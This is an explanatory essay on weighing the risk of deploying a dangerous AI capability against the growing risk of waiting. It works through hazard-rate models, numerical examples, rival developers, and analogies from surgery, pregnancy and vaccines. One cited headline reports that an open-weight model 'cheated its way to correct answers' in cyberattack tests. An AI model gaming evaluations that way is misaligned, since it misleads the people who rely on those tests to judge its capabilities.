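# When growing risks of delay justify deploying a risky AI capability

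## The choice between deploying now and waiting

Deciding when to deploy a dangerous AI model requires comparing the risks of deploying it now with the risks of waiting. Deployment, which means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, can cause serious harm through misuse or through the model's own behavior. Waiting leaves people exposed to any other danger the model could have protected them from, and this risk rises if that danger is growing. Much of the theory concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but by 2026 companies faced the same decision with models they had already built.

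In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Such findings can help defenders repair software, but they can also help attackers break into it. Anthropic chose to give access to about 50 organizations, most of which build or maintain critical software, instead of releasing the model to the public.

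Anthropic also expected its lead to be short. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Tests from October 2026 support that forecast in part. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported on 13 simulated attacks that the security company Irregular ran with GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In the trial described in Hacktron's *php2shell*, a security vendor gave five models a working exploit for the web language PHP and asked them to adapt it to a new target. Two closed models succeeded, one in about three and a half hours and the other in just over six,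 while GLM-5.3 and two other open models failed. The trial used only one exploit, so it is weak evidence of the size of the gap, but it suggests that the closed models still had a real lead.

### What goes into the comparison

Deployment risk (r) is the probability that deploying the capability now causes a specific harm, such as a cyberattack that cuts off power to a whole country. Baseline risk is the risk of serious harm while the capability stays undeployed, and it may change over time. The hazard rate (h) is baseline risk per unit of time, or the chance that the harm happens in the next month or year, given that it has not happened yet.

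A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a risk of about 11 percent over a year, rather than 12, because each month's 1 percent applies only to the cases in which every earlier month passed safely. The chance of getting through all twelve months is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886. Adding the monthly hazards is nearly right when they are low, but at 10 percent a month it would give an impossible 120 percent, when the correct figure is about 72.

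The risk of delay is the extra harm expected from waiting one more period. It includes only the part of the baseline risk that deployment would have removed, though people often equate it with the whole baseline risk. Let f be the share of the baseline hazard that a successful deployment removes. If the hazard is 1 percent a month and f is one half, waiting a month adds about half a percentage point of risk. If the hazard rises to 2 percent but f is zero, waiting a month adds no risk.

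Waiting adds risk, but it also benefits the developer, mainly by allowing time for safety work that lowers r. The crossover point is the time at which waiting one more period would add as much risk as it removes.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and that each further year of safety research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. He also assumed that a superintelligence with the right goals would be able to end all other existential risks (f = 1). If the only other risks were natural ones such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, a year's delay would remove one percentage point of AI risk and add 0.0001 of a point of natural risk. Delay would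 increase the total risk only if the other dangers together exceeded about 1 percent a year. McAleese acknowledges that the one-point rate of safety progress is a guess, but the natural risks are so small that delay would still be safer even if the true rate were much lower, so a case for hurrying has to rest on dangers that people create.

### State risk and step risk

State risk accumulates for as long as one remains in a given condition. Step risk, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls "transition risk", is the risk of moving out of that condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*. The entry uses an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk. Without efforts at deflection, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is one more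 year in which it could happen. Other things being equal, state risks are a reason to hurry, but step risks give no general reason to hurry or wait, since the danger of a transition depends on how well people prepare for it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the decision about AI to one facing a patient with severe heart disease. The patient's daily chance of a fatal heart attack is small but rising, and he can choose an operation that might kill him immediately. He can also wait for a better surgeon, but neither option is safe because he could die of the disease while waiting. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development have used, because a roulette player can avoid the risk by declining to play.

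The choice to release an AI model has the same structure as the choice to operate, but some differences change the calculation. A successful operation cures the patient, whereas a model that finds software flaws deals with only some of the danger. Misuse can also continue for as long as the model is available. A release therefore has an immediate risk, r, and a lasting effect on the hazard, f, which is negative if attackers gain more from the model than defenders do. Bostrom grants that deployment may be gradual, but he assumes a single launch to keep his analysis simple. In a gradual release, a developer can stop partway if the early signs are bad, unless it has published the weights.

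The baseline includes one-time transitions (steps) as well as ongoing conditions (states). McAleese points out that a longer wait for superintelligence leaves people to face other transitions, such as advances in synthetic biology, without its help. For a company with a flaw-finding model, the obvious step is a rival's release of a similar one. The hazard may be low before that release and much higher afterward, so an average rate for the year would overstate the earlier risk and understate the later one.

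### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Developers seldom explicitly compare the risks of deploying now with the risks of waiting. Most use a limit that triggers additional safeguards. This can be a risk threshold, which is based on the likelihood and severity of harm, or a capability threshold, which is based on what the model can do.

Risk thresholds are common in older industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the probability that criminals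 cause a given amount of economic damage.

Developers can define a capability threshold without estimating the probability of harm. One of Google DeepMind's, for instance, concerns whether a model can fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organizations. Evaluators can test for that far more easily than they can estimate how many such attacks will follow. But capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues note that risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared. If defenders fix most of the software that a model could attack, the risk falls even though the model remains above the threshold.

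They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the latter, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a reason to expect this to last. Well-grounded numbers may be out of reach until systems that clearly pose the danger exist, and by then the danger may already be significant. He therefore defends rough, provisional triggers that companies revise often. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

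A company can apply a capability threshold without estimating the probability of harm, but comparing deployment with waiting requires that probability and several others. Both capability thresholds and risk thresholds also leave out the harm that waiting allows, unless whoever set them already accounted for the benefits of deployment.

### Two arguments for deploying in a dangerous world

Developers and commentators who cite a worsening world as a reason to deploy may be making either of two arguments. The risk-reduction argument is that deployment removes more baseline risk than it adds. The small-addition argument is that deployment is acceptable because it adds little to a total that is already high. Both can start from the remark that the danger is here anyway, and people can easily slide from one to the other.

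An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose deployment carries a one-time risk of 2 percent, and the hazard afterwards depends on how deployment changes the baseline. The table gives the total chance of serious harm over a year.

| Baseline hazard | No deployment | Deployment removes half the hazard | Deployment removes none | Deployment adds a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 11.4% | 7.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
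| 2% a month | 21.5% | 13.1% | 23.1% | 27.7% |

When deployment removes half the hazard, doubling the baseline increases the benefit of deploying from under 4 percentage points to more than 8. When deployment removes none of the hazard, it raises the total in both rows. A higher baseline reduces the share of the hazard that deployment must remove to break even over the year, from about 17 percent when the monthly hazard is 1 percent to about 8 percent when it is 2 percent. That share never reaches zero, however, and a deployment that increases the hazard by a given proportion does more damage when the baseline is higher.

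The small-addition argument applies to the column in which deployment removes no existing risk. Deployment adds 1.8 points to an existing total of 11.4 in the safer world and 1.6 points to 21.5 in the more dangerous one. The addition is slightly smaller in the more dangerous world because more of the disasters that deployment would cause would have happened anyway. As a share of the existing total, it is less than half as large. The argument therefore sounds more persuasive in the more dangerous world, even though deployment still adds to the danger.

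*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) treats a superintelligence as one more actor able to end civilization, a power that many people, particularly molecular biologists, may already have. If every such actor is equally dangerous, civilization's expected lifespan is inversely proportional to their number, so each new actor shortens it by less than the one before. If there are already 3,000 such biologists, adding a superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as one of them is equivalent to adding 100 more biologists, which shortens the expected lifespan by about 3 percent.

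The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the choice of measure. The newcomer adds the same amount to the hazard rate whether it joins ten dangerous actors or ten thousand. The loss of lifespan looks small only because the other actors have already made the lifespan short. Every developer can also reason this way. If ten developers each add an independent 2 percent risk and consider their own share negligible, together they create a risk of about 18 percent.

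A developer could still defend a small addition to the risk by pointing to benefits such as faster research or cheaper services. Those benefits may be a good reason to deploy, but the high baseline risk adds almost nothing to that argument.

Anthropic's forecast that rivals will soon release similar models could support either argument. If they do, one more release might add little risk. Anthropic instead concluded that defenders should use the months before then to repair their software. This is a risk-reduction argument, and its strength depends on repairs, because a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed still counts toward the baseline. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Hacktron makes a similar point about the PHP flaws, which have a patch that some systems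 may go without for months or years.

### Where a growing risk of delay could come from

While a company waits, rival developers may release a comparable capability with weaker safeguards or none, and the company's restraint would then no longer keep that capability from attackers. Attackers may also get more out of the models they already have. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) described a wave of critical flaw disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that other global dangers may multiply because they stem from humanity's increasing power. People also continue to die of ordinary causes that the technology might prevent, at a rate Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day.

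Not all of these risks of delay are growing, and the evidence for growth is uneven. The daily death toll is very large but fairly steady. The October disclosures are an ambiguous sign, since a researcher with vetted access to an OpenAI model found the PHP flaws and worked with the maintainers to fix them. Hacktron saw many attempts to exploit the flaws in the following days but no convincing public evidence of exploitation at scale. A risk of delay also counts in favor of deploying a capability only if that capability would help reduce it. A model that finds software flaws may reduce the danger from hackers, but its developer cannot count deaths from heart disease as a harm of withholding it.

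## The rule for when to stop waiting

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model in which the crossover point comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the baseline hazard. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same condition to estimate the value of a one-month pause in AI development. Binder wrote about superintelligence and human extinction, but the reasoning applies to any capability that carries a one-time deployment risk and reduces some other danger.

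### Deriving the rule

In Binder's model, disaster can strike while the developer waits or at the moment of deployment. If deployment goes well, the danger is over. The chance of coming through is therefore a product of two factors:

chance of coming through = (chance of no disaster before deployment) × (1 − r)

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor and raises the second, 1 − r. With a hazard of h per year, the first factor shrinks at a proportional rate of h. If the deployment risk r falls at a proportional rate of s per year, then 1 − r grows by s × r per year, which is a proportional rate of s × r / (1 − r).

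The product keeps rising as long as the second factor grows faster than the first one shrinks. It peaks when the two rates are equal:

s × r / (1 − r) = h

Solving for r gives the deployment risk at which the developer should stop waiting:

r = h / (s + h)

Above this threshold, another month of waiting removes more risk than it adds. Below it, waiting adds more than it removes.

Suppose the deployment risk r is 20 percent and will fall to 18 percent over the next year. The chance that deployment goes well rises from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, so waiting that year is worthwhile if the hazard is below about 2.5 percent. Even without doing the division, the developer should wait if the yearly fall in deployment risk, in percentage points, is larger than the hazard, because the proportional gain is never smaller than the gain in points.

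Binder worked through two cases, both with deployment risk falling by 10 percent a year. The threshold is about 1 percent when the baseline hazard is 0.1 percent a year. It rises to about 9 percent when the hazard is 1 percent a year, a figure he thought might suit a government worried about its own survival in a nuclear war. Binder was surprised that risks of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

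Faster safety progress lowers the threshold, because each further month of waiting achieves more. It can either lengthen or shorten the wait, because the risk also falls faster. Suppose the deployment risk starts at 20 percent and there is a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year. If the risk falls at 2 percent a year, the developer should deploy immediately. If it falls at 10 percent a year, the developer should wait about 14 years. If it falls at a rate of 3 a year, which removes about 95 percent of the risk annually, the wait is about a year and a half. Bostrom also finds, in more elaborate models, that very fast and very slow progress both favor an early launch.

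The condition identifies a peak, but there may be a higher one later. With steady safety progress and a hazard that is constant or rising, there is only one peak, because the gain from waiting shrinks while the risk from waiting does not. Uneven progress can produce several peaks. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. A developer that compared the two rates just before such a burst would deploy too early.

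Binder's model also implies that if the hazard never falls below some fixed level, disaster is eventually certain without deployment, so deploying at some point is better than never deploying, however dangerous the system is. This conclusion depends on the hazard lasting forever. If the hazard started at 1 percent a year and halved every ten years, the chance of avoiding disaster indefinitely without deploying would be about 87 percent, so a capability whose deployment risk never fell below 13 percent should stay undeployed.

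### When deployment removes only part of the hazard

Binder assumes that a successful deployment ends the danger. If it removes only a share f of the baseline hazard, people face the full hazard h while the developer waits and a hazard of (1 − f) × h after deployment. The cost of waiting is the difference, f × h, so the condition becomes

s × r / (1 − r) = f × h

and the threshold becomes

r = fh / (s + fh)

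If the hazard is 1 percent a year and deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is 9.1 percent when deployment removes the whole hazard, 4.8 percent when it removes half, and 1 percent when it removes a tenth. Removing a tenth of a 1 percent hazard justifies as much deployment risk as removing all of a 0.1 percent hazard.

If a deployment removes none of the baseline hazard (f = 0), the threshold is zero, however high the hazard is. By contrast, a deployment that removed all of a 20 percent annual hazard could justify a risk of up to 67 percent. If f is negative, waiting reduces the hazard as well as the deployment risk, and the formula gives no positive threshold. Growth in the hazard raises the threshold only if the capability reduces the part that is growing.

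The developer also has to measure r, h and f for the same kind of harm. Other harms belong in a separate calculation that weights each one.

### A worked example

Suppose a capability has a deployment risk of 20 percent, which falls at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, or about 26 percent annually. The baseline hazard starts at 0.5 percent a year and doubles every two years. These invented numbers describe a case where the capability is too dangerous to deploy at first, but the world is becoming more dangerous without it.

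The table gives the chance of coming through ten years for different deployment dates. The thresholds assume that deployment removes the whole hazard.

| Year of deployment | Deployment risk | Threshold | Ten-year chance, f = 1 | Ten-year chance, f = 0.5 | Ten-year chance, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.6% | 80.0% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 3.2% | 87.7% | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 6.3% | 90.0% | 73.5% | 60.1% |
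| 6 | 3.3% | 11.8% | 87.4% | 73.5% | 61.8% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 21.1% | 79.1% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Never | none | none | 63.9% | 63.9% | 63.9% |

If deployment removes the whole hazard, the crossover point comes at about year 4, when the falling deployment risk and the rising threshold are both about 6 percent. The hazard accumulated over the first four years is about 4.3 percent, which leaves a 95.8 percent chance of reaching year 4 without disaster. Deployment then has a 94 percent chance of going well, so the chance of both is 90 percent.

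With a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year, the crossover would come at about year 8.3, when deployment risk had fallen to 1.6 percent. The growing hazard therefore cuts the wait by more than half and raises the acceptable risk almost fourfold. It still does not justify deploying at the start, when deployment risk is 20 percent and the threshold is 1.6 percent.

When deployment removes only half the hazard, the crossover moves to about year 5 and the best ten-year chance is about 74 percent. When it removes none, deploying at any date is worse than never deploying. Deploying later does less damage, but only because the deployment risk has fallen further.

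The peak is also fairly flat. With f = 1, deploying in year 3 or year 5 gives a chance of just over 89 percent, less than one percentage point below the maximum. Deploying immediately lowers the chance by ten points, as does waiting until a little before year 8. A developer with these numbers would gain little from working out the date to the month, but much from avoiding both extremes.

The crossover is the best date for a developer that will eventually deploy. Whether to deploy at all depends on how long the protection lasts, because people bear the deployment risk at once and receive the benefit gradually. The benefit of deploying in year 4 offsets the 6 percent risk by about year 6, because the hazard it removes is so large by then. With the constant hazard, the benefit of deploying in year 8.3 takes more than three years to offset a risk of only 1.6 percent. Never deploying would therefore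 be slightly safer over a ten-year period, at 95.1 percent against 94.3 percent, but deploying would be safer over twenty years.

### Comparing "now" only with "never"

A developer in the worked example could argue that it should deploy immediately because deployment carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, while the risk over the next decade without deployment is 36 percent.

Both figures are correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the developer can also deploy later. Waiting until year 4 reduces the total risk to 10 percent, half that of deploying now. The comparison is even less helpful with f = 0.5. Deploying now and never deploying are then almost equal, at 64.0 and 63.9 percent, and waiting about five years is roughly ten points better than either.

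This comparison becomes more misleading over longer periods, because the accumulated risk of never deploying keeps growing while the risk of deploying now stays the same. Over fifteen years, the chance of getting through safely without deploying falls to about 7 percent, so comparing with "never" would favor deploying immediately even at a risk of 90 percent. The error is easier to make when the hazard is growing, because most of the accumulated risk then lies in later years, and the developer could avoid that risk by deploying before then.

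Economists know the same mistake from investment decisions. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers a factory that costs $800 and can make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today is worth $300 after costs, so it is better than never building. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Building today therefore gives up $86, even though it is profitable by the usual test.

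Pindyck's firm waits for information, while Binder's developer waits for the deployment risk to fall. Either would be mistaken to act now just because that is better than never acting, since acting later could be better still. But the firm would do better to build immediately if the factory cost less than $642, because the revenue lost by waiting would then exceed the value of learning the new price.

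Sometimes the choice really is now or never. Pindyck mentions a patent about to expire and a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. A model that finds software flaws might be in a similar position if its main use is to repair software before a rival releases something comparable. The developer should then compare deploying now with deploying on the last date that would still help, which may be weeks or months away.

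The opposite error is to compare the whole deployment risk with the hazard of a single year. In year 4 of the worked example, deployment carries a risk of 6 percent and another year of waiting carries a risk of 2.4 percent. Comparing these figures wrongly favors waiting, because a developer that waits a year will still face most of the deployment risk afterward. The delay lowers that risk by only 1.6 percentage points, less than the 2.4 it adds.

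McAleese proposes, as a rule of thumb, that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of other existential risks. This compares levels of risk, but the timing decision depends on how fast those levels change. The rule works reasonably well when safety improves in proportion to the remaining danger, because a large risk then falls by more percentage points a year than a small one. It fails when safety work has stalled. If deployment risk is stuck at 50 percent, waiting ten years won't reduce it, however small the other risks are, and the wait is worthwhile only if the developer should not deploy at all.

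### If the decision is not made once

Binder's model has a single launch, but a developer can deploy in stages. An early stage can be worthwhile even when the risk of full deployment is above the threshold, if that stage carries much less risk and removes some of the hazard. The developer can apply the rule to each stage, using the risk and protection that the stage adds.

*The AI Dilemma* describes and extends a different model by the economist Jones, in which society can turn AI on for a chosen length of time and then shut it down. While the AI runs, the economy grows unusually fast and the risk of extinction accumulates. If all the danger comes from continued use and shutting down ends it, r is zero and the choice depends only on f. The developer should then keep the capability running as long as it removes more hazard than it adds. Publishing the weights rules out such a shutdown, because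 nobody can recall every copy.

A developer may also learn how dangerous the capability is while waiting. Bostrom models this with safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. The developer starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Under the best plan, the developer launches quickly if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing.

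In the worked example, suppose the initial 20 percent risk is the average of two equally likely cases, 2 percent and 38 percent, and half a year of testing reveals which is true. The developer should then deploy as soon as the test is finished if the risk is 2 percent, and wait until about year 5 if it is 38 percent. Compared with deploying at year 4 in both cases, this raises the overall chance of avoiding disaster from 90 to about 92 percent. The benefit disappears if the developer would deploy on the same date whatever the tests found.

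Protection may also take time, as it did when Anthropic's partners found flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. If protection begins a year after deployment, a month's delay now exposes people to an extra month of next year's hazard. When the hazard is rising, this makes delay more harmful and the crossover earlier, by about half a year in the worked example. The effect is larger if the hazard is about to jump. If a developer expects a rival's release in six months and its partners need six months to repair their software, it should use the hazard after that release to calculate the harm from waiting today.

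### Other developers

The model assumes a single decider who controls the date. But as Bostrom points out, nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and the people who could influence the timing want different things. If several developers can each deploy, the first one to conclude that its risk is low enough sets the date for everyone. That developer may have the safest system or the most optimistic estimate of its risk.

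A rival can change the best date even for a developer that cares only about safety. Suppose the developer in the worked example knows that a rival will deploy in year 2 with a 15 percent risk of disaster, and that either company's system would remove the whole hazard if it worked. If the developer keeps to its plan to wait until year 4, the rival goes first, and the chance of avoiding both the hazard and a deployment disaster is about 84 percent. If the developer deploys just before the rival, with a risk of 11 percent, that chance is about 88 percent. The developer should now accept almost twice the deployment risk it would have accepted alone, and the chance is still lower than the 90 percent it could have achieved with no rival.

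This argument for going first depends on the developer being safer than its rival. If both systems carried a 15 percent risk, deploying first would not reduce the risk. If two developers each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, but both will see a reason to go first.

Developers may also want to be first for profit or power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would harm all players equally, and shows that this harm cancels out of the comparison that determines when a player moves. A player that waits may lose its independence if a rival succeeds, or suffer the catastrophe if the rival's system goes wrong. Since it suffers the same catastrophe whoever causes it, a worse catastrophe gives it no more reason to wait. This result is much less troubling if waiting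 would prevent the catastrophe, for instance because the rival would also wait or would launch a safer system.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when rivals would stop. Two firms earn more as their technology advances, but advancing it raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm with no rival would continue as long as the proportional rate at which further progress raised its profits exceeded the hazard. This condition resembles Binder's, except that the hazard comes from going ahead and a firm avoids it by stopping. Because the hazard comes from developing the technology rather than using it, the results apply only indirectly to release decisions.

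If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a single firm would, but they eventually stop. At some point the danger is high enough that each firm would stop if its rival did, and each knows that its rival would see it stop and follow. When firms learn of each other's decisions only after long delays, this reasoning can fail, and there are then outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

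Distrust can also keep firms from stopping. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, both continue until disaster strikes, even if both would have preferred to stop together. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly detect a rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if their competitors also paused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

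Under Binder's rule, rivals affect both the date and f, the share of the hazard that the developer's own deployment would remove. A rival's release can raise the hazard, but it can also lower f, because defenders may then already have an equivalent tool. The prospect of a rival's release therefore strengthens the case for deployment only if the developer's capability would still protect people once the rival's version is available.

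### If some outcomes are better than others

Binder counts every good outcome as equally good and every disaster as equally bad. He also assumes that a good outcome is so valuable that what happens before deployment can be ignored. A developer that maximizes only the chance of a good outcome would wait decades for a small gain in safety if the hazard during the wait were low enough.

Delay can also lower the value of a successful deployment, by depriving people of benefits in the meantime, or raise it, by giving institutions time to prepare. If the value falls by 1 percent for each year of delay, the developer adds one percentage point to the annual hazard, which moves the crossover in the worked example from about year 4 to a little after year 3. If the value rises by 1 percent a year, the developer subtracts a point, and a constant hazard below 1 percent would then give no reason to stop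 waiting. The adjustment is much larger in Bostrom's main models, which count the years of life that existing people stand to gain.

The severity of the harms matters too. If the disaster that deployment could cause is ten times as bad as the one it would prevent, the acceptable risk is roughly a tenth of what it would be if they were equally bad, as long as the probabilities are low. A developer that gives equal weight to all serious cyberattacks could accept too high a risk of one that shuts down a country's power supply to prevent one that shuts down a single hospital.

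## Similar decisions in medicine, transport and climate

Applying Binder's rule requires estimates of a hazard, a deployment risk and how fast each changes. AI developers mostly have to guess these numbers, but doctors have measured them for some interventions that become more worthwhile as the risk of waiting grows. Regulators of vaccines and driverless cars have faced comparable choices with weaker evidence than doctors have, and solar geoengineering researchers have weaker evidence still.

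### Aortic aneurysms

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen. Most cause no symptoms until they burst, and wider ones burst more often. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* cites a pooled analysis of 1,514 patients who were too unwell for planned surgery. The yearly risk of bursting was 3.5 percent for aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm, 4.1 percent for those of 6.1 to 7.0 cm, and 6.3 percent for those over 7.0 cm. Surgeons offered emergency repair to 54 of the 171 patients whose aneurysms burst, and 58 percent of those 54 died.

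A planned operation can prevent an aneurysm from rupturing, but it can also kill the patient. The patient faces that risk at once, while the protection builds up over years. Surgeons have long agreed that large aneurysms justify the operation. The primer cites an early study of aneurysms over 6 cm in which 49 percent of patients were alive five years after open surgery, compared with 17 percent of those under observation. Surgeons tend to operate on healthier patients, which may explain part of that gap.

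The case for operating on smaller aneurysms was less clear, so two trials randomly assigned patients to early open surgery or to surveillance. *The – Not So – Solid 5.5 cm Threshold for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* describes both. The UK Small Aneurysm Trial enrolled 1,090 patients from 1991, and the American ADAM trial enrolled 1,136 from 1992. Patients under surveillance had regular scans and could have surgery later if the aneurysm grew too large. Neither trial found that early surgery improved survival for aneurysms smaller than 5.5 cm, and 5.5 cm became the usual threshold for surgery.

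The trials therefore compared operating now with operating later if necessary, not just with never operating. They tested aneurysms only up to about 5.5 cm, so they show that the crossover is no lower than that, but it could be higher. Doctors can still apply this threshold using only a scan. In this respect it is like a capability threshold for AI, except that the trials had already tested what happens to patients below it.

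Doctors have since studied how safe it is to wait. *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance* covers 18,652 men in a British screening program, 980 of whom died while under surveillance. The researchers could attribute 29 of those deaths to rupture, or about 1 for every 640 men under surveillance, and did not know the cause of another 103. Rupture accounted for 14.5 percent of deaths among men whose aneurysms initially measured 4.5 to 5.4 cm, and 2.1 percent among men with smaller ones.

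Most of the others died of cancer, heart disease and other conditions that aneurysm surgery does not treat, so f is small if the hazard is death from any cause.

According to *Aneurysms—from traumatology to screening*, however, total mortality after eight years was lower in the early-surgery group, probably because of healthier habits, especially around smoking. The trial detected this effect because it counted all deaths, whereas a calculation from the rates of rupture and surgical death would have missed it.

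Surgeons also gained a less invasive method, endovascular repair, in which they line the weakened artery from the inside. Two trials published in 2004 found that it had a short-term advantage over open surgery for aneurysms larger than 5 to 5.5 cm. Records of 45,660 Medicare patients confirmed the early advantage but showed that patients needed further procedures more often after endovascular repair. A safer operation should be worthwhile at a smaller diameter, though the later procedures offset some of that gain. A threshold based on open repair may therefore be wrong for the newer method.

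### Prolonged pregnancy

A pregnancy is at term from 37 weeks, and each further week until birth carries a risk of stillbirth. *Risks of stillbirth and neonatal death with advancing gestation at term* (Muglu, Rather and colleagues, 2019) combined 13 studies covering 15 million pregnancies and 17,830 stillbirths. It estimated one additional stillbirth for every 1,449 pregnancies that continue from 40 to 41 weeks, and for every 604 that continue from 41 to 42.

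Birth at 37 weeks is riskier for the newborn than birth at 38, so waiting has a benefit at first. The table compares that benefit with the risk of stillbirth, per 1,000 pregnancies. The stillbirth figures are calculated from Muglu and colleagues' counts using their method, which divides each week's stillbirths by the number of women pregnant at the start of the week minus half the number who gave birth during it. The changes in newborn deaths are Muglu and colleagues' own estimates.

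| Week | Stillbirths during the week | Change in newborn deaths if birth comes a week later | Net change in deaths from waiting a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 38 | 0.5 | about 0 | +0.5 |
| 39 | 0.6 | about 0 | +0.7 |
| 40 | 1.0 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| 41 | 1.6 | +0.3 | +1.9 |

If we count only deaths, the risk of waiting overtakes the risk of delivering at about 38 weeks of pregnancy. From then on, waiting makes birth little or no safer for the newborn, while the risk of stillbirth keeps rising.

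Yet when Muglu and colleagues wrote, doctors routinely offered induction, or starting labor artificially, only after 41 weeks. One reason is that at 38 weeks they would have to induce more than 2,000 women to prevent one death, and induction has drawbacks. *Maternal and perinatal outcomes after implementation of a more active management* notes that observational studies have linked it to more interventions during labor and to uterine rupture, although randomized trials suggest it does not increase cesarean sections. The point at which inducing becomes better than waiting comes later if the calculation includes the burden on every woman and not just deaths.

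The figures also come from observational data, and babies born at 37 weeks may differ in health from those still in the womb. Muglu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for such differences. They also found that Black women were 1.5 to 2 times as likely as white women to have a stillbirth at every week of term, so a single date for everyone may be too late for some groups.

Only trials could show whether inducing labor at a given date would save lives. *Effects of induction of labour versus expectant management*, the plan for a Dutch trial called INDEX, explains that most early trials had compared induction with waiting far beyond 42 weeks. Dutch doctors already induced labor at 42 weeks, so those trials could not show whether inducing at 41 weeks would be better.

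INDEX and a Swedish trial, SWEPIS, made the narrower comparison between inducing labour at 41 weeks and waiting until 42 weeks. *Induction of labour at 41 weeks or expectant management until 42 weeks* reports that INDEX did not show that waiting was no worse than induction. SWEPIS had included 2,760 women when its safety board recommended stopping it, because six babies had died in the group that waited and none in the group induced at 41 weeks. Sweden later moved to more active management of late pregnancies.

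Six deaths among roughly 1,380 women is about 1 in 230, a much larger effect than the 1 in 604 from the pooled studies. Trials that stop early because of a striking difference tend to overestimate it, so 1 in 604 is probably closer to the truth. Deaths at this stage are so rare that they are hard to measure even in large trials. Knight, Cromwell and colleagues (2017) used English hospital records in *Perinatal mortality associated with induction of labour versus expectant management* because a trial of induction at 39 weeks in older first-time mothers had been too small to measure the effect on deaths.

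### The AstraZeneca vaccine

The danger from an epidemic can fall as well as rise, unlike the danger in a pregnancy, which rises on a predictable schedule. In early 2021, British regulators found a possible link between AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine and a rare type of blood clot that could kill or disable. The clots appeared to be more common in younger people, who were the least likely to become seriously ill with COVID-19.

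In April 2021 the Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studied how to communicate risk, charted the two risks by age in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine*. It estimated how many intensive-care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks at three levels of infection. The table gives its figures per 100,000 people.

| Age | Admissions prevented, low infection (March) | Admissions prevented, medium infection (February) | Admissions prevented, high infection (winter peak) | Clots caused |
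|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 | 0.2 |

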